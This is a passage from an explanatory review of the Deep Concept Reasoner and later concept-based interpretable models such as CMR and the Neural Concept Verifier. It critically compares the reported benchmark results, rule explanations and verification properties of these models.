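Decision trees and logistic regression score zero automatically because they apply the same rules to the whole dataset. DCR writes a new rule for every input, so its three zeros are a good result, especially on Mutagenicity, where rules can differ in many ways. The exception is Dot, where DCR's average is slightly worse than the ReLU network's and its results varied widely, with a reported spread of 0.614. On this dataset, DCR has to write different rules for inputs with the same concept values, so a small change to an input is more likely to change its rule.

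To test the counterfactual search, Barbiero and colleagues tracked each model's confidence in its original prediction as they inverted more concepts. A small area under the resulting curve means that confidence fell quickly, so the explanation had identified concepts that mattered to the prediction.

| Model | XOR | Trigonometry | Dot | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.339 | 0.395 | 0.443 | 0.185 |
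| Logistic regression | 0.992 | 0.451 | 0.530 | 0.347 |
| ReLU network | 0.622 | 0.469 | 0.448 | 0.279 |
| LIME on XGBoost | 0.674 | 0.424 | 0.450 | 0.249 |
| XGBoost | 0.680 | 0.739 | 0.804 | 0.924 |
| DCR | 0.344 | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.705 |

Barbiero and colleagues write that DCR has the lowest value on three of the four datasets, but their table shows this only for Trigonometry and Dot. On XOR, the decision tree is lower by 0.005, which is effectively a tie. Most of the reported spreads are between 0.3 and 0.5, larger than DCR's lead on either Trigonometry or Dot.

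On Mutagenicity, DCR did worse than every model except XGBoost without LIME. Barbiero and colleagues call its confidence there "a bit higher" than that of the interpretable models, but at 0.705 it is about twice the value for logistic regression and almost four times that for the decision tree. They attribute the higher confidence to rules that give equal relevance to many concepts. If the rule stays fixed, that cannot be the full explanation, because one clearly false literal makes even a long rule false. DCR may have rewritten its rules after each inversion, or the other class's rule may also have been false, leaving the original class ranked first.

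The published counterfactuals for Dot show another limit. In both examples, the model's prediction changes when both concepts change. But reversing both arrows also inverts both concepts, and it leaves the dot product unchanged. The counterfactuals therefore describe the model's behaviour, but not a real relationship between the concepts and the class.

### What the rules reveal about mistakes

To test whether the rules help to explain mistakes, Barbiero and colleagues examined one misclassified example from XOR and four from Trigonometry.

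In the XOR example, both concepts were false and DCR predicted class 0 with the rule "not c₀ and not c₁", but the label was 1. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the rule was correct and that DCR had exposed an error in how the data was generated.

The dataset's definition makes this unlikely. The label is the XOR of the ground-truth concepts, so two false concepts always give class 0, and the PyTorch Concepts code computes it the same way. A label of 1 means that exactly one of the two numbers was above 0.5. The concept encoder probably missed that number, which could easily happen with an input such as (0.3, 0.501). If so, the rule was right for the concepts the encoder detected, and the error was in those concepts.

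Barbiero and colleagues attribute the Trigonometry mistakes to wrongly detected concepts, but the encoder may have detected every concept correctly. In all four examples, the first concept was false and the second true, and that combination does not determine the class. If the first two hidden numbers are −3 and 1, for instance, "not c₀ and c₁" describes them accurately, but the correct class is 0. If DCR writes that rule for class 1, the error comes from the rule generator. The rule would look the same if a concept had been wrongly detected, so a user needs to know the true concept values to tell the two errors apart.

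## Later tests, the objection to rules written per input, and redesigns

A user can read a DCR rule only after the input has arrived. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024), Debot, Giannini and colleagues objected that users therefore cannot inspect the model's overall behaviour, add rules written by experts, or verify the model before use. Four of the six researchers, including Barbiero, had also worked on DCR.

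Suppose a shop wants a guarantee that its till never classifies a blue object as a banana. Someone can check every branch of a decision tree, but DCR may produce a new rule for the next photograph even after they have read its rules for thousands of others. Barbiero and colleagues had already listed this as a limitation.

### What the rule decides and what the embeddings decide

The Dot dataset shows how much can depend on the choice of rule. Both concepts can be true for two pairs of arrows even though one pair is in the positive class and the other is in the negative class.

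DCR can separate them by writing different rules. For the positive class, it can write "c₁ and c₂" for the first pair, which is true, and "c₁ and not c₂" for the second, which is false. For the negative class, it can swap the two rules. A user would then read "c₁ and c₂" as the reason that the first pair is positive and also as the reason that the second is negative.

DCR's equations show how far this can go. When the roles φᵢ, the relevances and the truth values cᵢ are all exactly 0 or 1, the output for one class is

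ŷ = 1 if φᵢ = cᵢ for every relevant concept
ŷ = 0 if φᵢ ≠ cᵢ for at least one relevant concept

Suppose the embedding of c₂ contains both the concept's truth value and the correct class. The role network can then return the truth value when the class is positive and its opposite when the class is negative. If c₂ is relevant and the other concepts' roles match their truth values, the output always equals the correct class, whatever the concepts are. Evaluating the rule then only reproduces an answer already contained in the embedding.

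Embeddings can hold this kind of information, as those for "has white wings" did in the CEM bird experiment.

In DCR's defence, its rule still shows which concepts entered the last step and how, which a CEM's linear layer does not. Any model that classifies Dot accurately must use information beyond the two truth values, so DCR did not create this problem.

How much a reader learns from a rule depends largely on whether the rule recurs across examples. On MNIST-Addition, DCR generated each correct rule for dozens of examples, and the rules matched ordinary arithmetic. On Dot, someone who collects the rules could notice the same conjunction under both classes, which suggests that something outside the rules determines the class.

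### A rulebook that people can check in advance

Debot and colleagues' alternative, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), chooses rules from a fixed list. For each class it learns a rulebook, with at most 5 rules on face photographs and 20 on digit addition. The rules have the same form as DCR's. A neural network called the selector reads the input and gives each rule a probability. The output is

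ŷ = Σⱼ p(rule j | input) × (truth value of rule j)

Suppose the rulebook for "banana" contains "yellow and not round" for ripe bananas and "not soft and not round and not yellow" for unripe ones. For a soft yellow banana, the first rule is true and the second is false. If the selector gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 0.9.

The shop can now check some properties before installing the till. Both rules contain "not round", so the model can never classify a fruit as a banana if it detects "round", whichever rule the selector chooses. The guarantee covers only detected concepts, so a round fruit that the encoder misreads may still be classified as a banana. The shop also can't rule out from the rulebook that a cucumber will pass as an unripe banana, because the two have the same truth values and the result depends on the selector.

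Debot and colleagues verified similar properties on real data. In a 12-concept model for face photographs, every usable rule for "wavy hair" contained "not bald", so the model could never predict wavy hair for someone it had detected as bald.

They also tested whether CMR ignores irrelevant concepts, which DCR's artificial datasets had not tested properly. The task was to classify coloured digits as odd or even, with red and green among the concepts. In every run, CMR found the correct rules and marked both colours as irrelevant.

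A fixed rulebook also lets experts intervene during training. In an experiment on digit addition, Debot and colleagues made the rulebook too small to hold all the correct rules, so CMR learned vague ones, such as a rule for the sum 3 that covered both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0. When the researchers added a separate rule for 1 + 2 and continued training, the vague rule narrowed to 3 + 0.

### When the selector makes the decision

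CMR does not remove the problem that Dot exposes. Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can match any neural network that makes yes-or-no classifications, whatever its concepts are. The proof needs only three rules:

1. A rule in which every concept is irrelevant, so it is always true.
2. A rule that requires every concept to be present.
3. A rule that requires every concept to be absent.

To predict "yes", the selector chooses the first rule. To predict "no", it chooses the second rule if at least one concept is absent and the third if all are present, because the chosen rule is then false. The selector can therefore produce either answer for any input, so the rules don't explain its predictions.

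The paper acknowledges that with these rules "the selector simply becomes a proxy for y", where y is the class. Its remedy is to train for rules that resemble typical examples. Whenever CMR uses a rule for a positive example, an extra term in the training objective multiplies together one factor per concept:

| Role of the concept in the rule | Factor |
|---|---|
| Matches the example | 1 |
| Irrelevant | 0.5 |
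| Contradicts the example | 0 |

With three concepts, the always-true rule scores 0.5³ = 0.125, while a rule that matches the example on every concept scores 1. If the selector uses one rule for both soft and hard bananas, treating "soft" as irrelevant scores best, because either of the other two roles would score 0 on some bananas.

This discourages empty rules but does not eliminate them. On CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews, the learned rulebook has an always-true rule for positive reviews and another for negative ones. It also has rules that can never be true because they require the food to be good, bad and unmentioned at once. When CMR was given a single concept on face photographs, it learned essentially the three rules from the proof. Users can see such rules in the rulebook before using the model, but they can't tell from it how often the selector will choose them.

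In another experiment on the reviews, Debot and colleagues gave CMR the rules of a decision tree and prevented it from learning any others. CMR was still more accurate than the tree, and they attribute the difference to its selector.

### DCR in the 2024 comparison

The same paper reports new results for DCR on six tasks. The result for birds is an AUC score, where 50 equals guessing. The others are the percentage of examples on which the model got every label right. For faces, the labels are wavy hair, black hair and sex.

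| Task | Decision tree | CEM | DCR | CMR | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | 96.73 | 92.44 | 90.70 | 97.25 | 83.26 |
| Digit addition without concepts for 0 and 1 | 77.63 | 92.94 | 92.24 | 94.65 | 83.26 |
| Coloured digits, odd or even | 99.44 | 99.32 | 98.99 | 99.12 | 99.19 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 49.60 | 65.44 | 35.65 | 63.17 | 65.33 |
| Birds (CUB) | 51.83 | 57.03 | 50.00 | 60.07 | 64.07 |
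| Reviews (CEBaB) | 83.15 | 83.30 | 67.30 | 85.14 | 88.67 |

In 2023, DCR's main advantage was that it beat readable models such as decision trees. Here it beat the tree on only one task, digit addition without concepts for 0 and 1. Embeddings should help on that task because its concept set is incomplete. The concept set for faces is also incomplete, but DCR was 14 points behind the tree there. DCR detected the facial concepts almost as well as the CEM did (85.35% against 87.57%), so most of the gap must come from the task predictor.

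In the addition task, Debot and colleagues also replaced all detected digits with the correct ones. This raised CMR's accuracy from 97.25% to 100%, but DCR's only from 90.70% to 94.11%. A model with the right rule for every sum would make no mistakes when given the correct digits, so DCR's remaining errors come from its rules.

Part of the reason is probably that DCR received an embedding that the network computed separately from the corrected concepts, so a correction could not change the rule. If the network misread a 7 as a 1, DCR might write a rule for "the first digit is 1". Correcting the digit to 7 would make that rule false without producing the right one. In this task, CMR's selector received the detected digits themselves, so corrections could reach both the selector and the rule.

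Several other settings differed from the 2023 experiments:

| Setting | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth degrees | Unrounded | Rounded to 0 or 1 |
| Fuzzy logic | Gödel | Product |
| τ | 100 | 10 |
| Source of embeddings | Mostly a CEM, with one embedding per concept | Ordinary network layers |

Debot and colleagues rounded the truth degrees in every model to prevent leakage, which is fair. The switch to product logic may have hurt DCR more, especially on the bird dataset, where its AUC was exactly 50 in every run. If 112 concepts start with similar scores, DCR's formula gives each a relevance of nearly 1 at τ = 10. If their roles also start near 0.5, every literal is worth about 0.5, and the product of all 112 is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. Training may never recover from outputs that small. With Gödel logic, the output would start at about 0.5. Debot and colleagues did not test this explanation.

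The bird task was also very unbalanced, with each species making up about 0.5% of the examples. Debot and colleagues gave negative examples less weight when they trained CMR, the rival model they were proposing, but they describe no such correction for DCR. They also tuned several of CMR's settings for each dataset.

The digit addition result also suggests that this version of DCR was weaker than the original. In 2023, DCR reached 97.4% without digit labels, while in this test it reached 90.70% with them. Part of the gap may come from the stricter measure, which requires the right answer for all 19 possible sums. The comparison is good evidence that DCR is sensitive to its settings, but weaker evidence of how well it can perform.

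### Tests with larger concept sets

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) tested DCR with 10,000 concepts, far more than in any earlier experiment. In the paper's own model, NCV, one network learns to pick a few helpful concepts and another learns to pick misleading ones. A third network has to classify the image from the helpful concepts without being fooled by the misleading ones.

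| Dataset | DCR (%) | NCV (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 51.76 | 83.32 |
| COCOLogic (photographs classified by logical rules) | 38.61 | 75.42 |
| ImageNet-1k (photographs, 1,000 classes) | Did not finish | 67.04 |

On ImageNet-1k, DCR took more than three days per pass through the training data. It produces a role and a relevance for every class-concept pair, or 20 million numbers per image. Barbiero and colleagues had found that running time almost levelled off as they added concepts, but they had tested at most 150 concepts.

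The accuracy gap is harder to interpret because NCV received its concepts from CLIP, a model already trained to match images with text. DCR had to learn to detect the same concepts with a ResNet-18, an image network that Turan and colleagues trained from scratch. They tried 36 combinations of settings per dataset, but none removed that disadvantage.

DCR's concept labels were also a poor fit for logic rules, which work best when truth degrees are close to 0 or 1. The labels were CLIP similarity scores, rescaled from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1. A phrase with a similarity of 0 to the photograph therefore counted as half true, and one with a similarity of 0.3 had a truth degree of 0.65. The test shows that DCR scales badly to very large concept sets, but it cannot separate the quality of DCR's rules from the quality of its concepts.

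In a third test, *COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) gave DCR a better encoder, a CEM built on a pretrained ResNet-50. Three of the researchers had also worked on NCV. Their dataset has ten logical rules about everyday photographs, such as "exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza", and includes near misses, such as a photograph with all three objects. The table compares DCR with two other models that use ResNet-50 and with a small neural network that received the true object labels.

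| Model | Balanced accuracy (%) | Accuracy on near misses (%) | Accuracy on positive examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 82.3 | 48.5 | 76.6 |
| Bottleneck model with a small neural network as predictor | 86.7 | 32.9 | 90.9 |
| ResNet-50 without concepts | 86.8 | 40.5 | 86.5 |
| Small neural network with true labels | 99.6 | 94.3 | 99.6 |

DCR had the lowest balanced accuracy of the models in the study, but tied for the best result on near misses among models without the true labels. It answered "no" more often than the bottleneck model did, which helps on near misses and hurts on positive examples. Both models average about 62% across near misses and positive examples, so DCR's near-miss result doesn't mean that it had learned the rules better.

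Steinmann and colleagues blame DCR's results on noisy concept detection and the large number of concepts. The network given correct object labels learned the rules almost perfectly, which supports the first explanation. DCR's results also varied more between runs than the other models' results, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points on near misses.

### Later designs

Most later work by Barbiero and his collaborators keeps DCR's division of labour between neural networks and logic, which Debot and colleagues named Neural Interpretable Reasoning in the CMR paper.

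*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) extended CMR's use of rules to the concepts themselves. In earlier models, a neural network detects every concept directly. The hierarchical model detects only some concepts this way and derives the rest with rules. For example, it might derive "danger in front" from "pedestrian present" and use that to decide whether a car should brake. If a user corrects "pedestrian present", the correction can also change "danger in front" and the decision. The model learns which concepts depend on which, and an ordering of the concepts prevents circular rules.

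This version also rounds concepts before using them in rules, partly to prevent leakage. But its selector still takes an embedding of the input, and the paper proves that two rules per concept are enough to match any yes-or-no classifier. For example, exactly one of the rules "yellow" and "not yellow" is true for any input, so a selector that can choose freely between them can give any answer.

*LogicCBMs* (2025) combines concepts with fuzzy logic in another way, using differentiable logic gates. These gates add capacity to the predictor while keeping it readable. In experiments, the models improved accuracy and responded well when people corrected their concepts.
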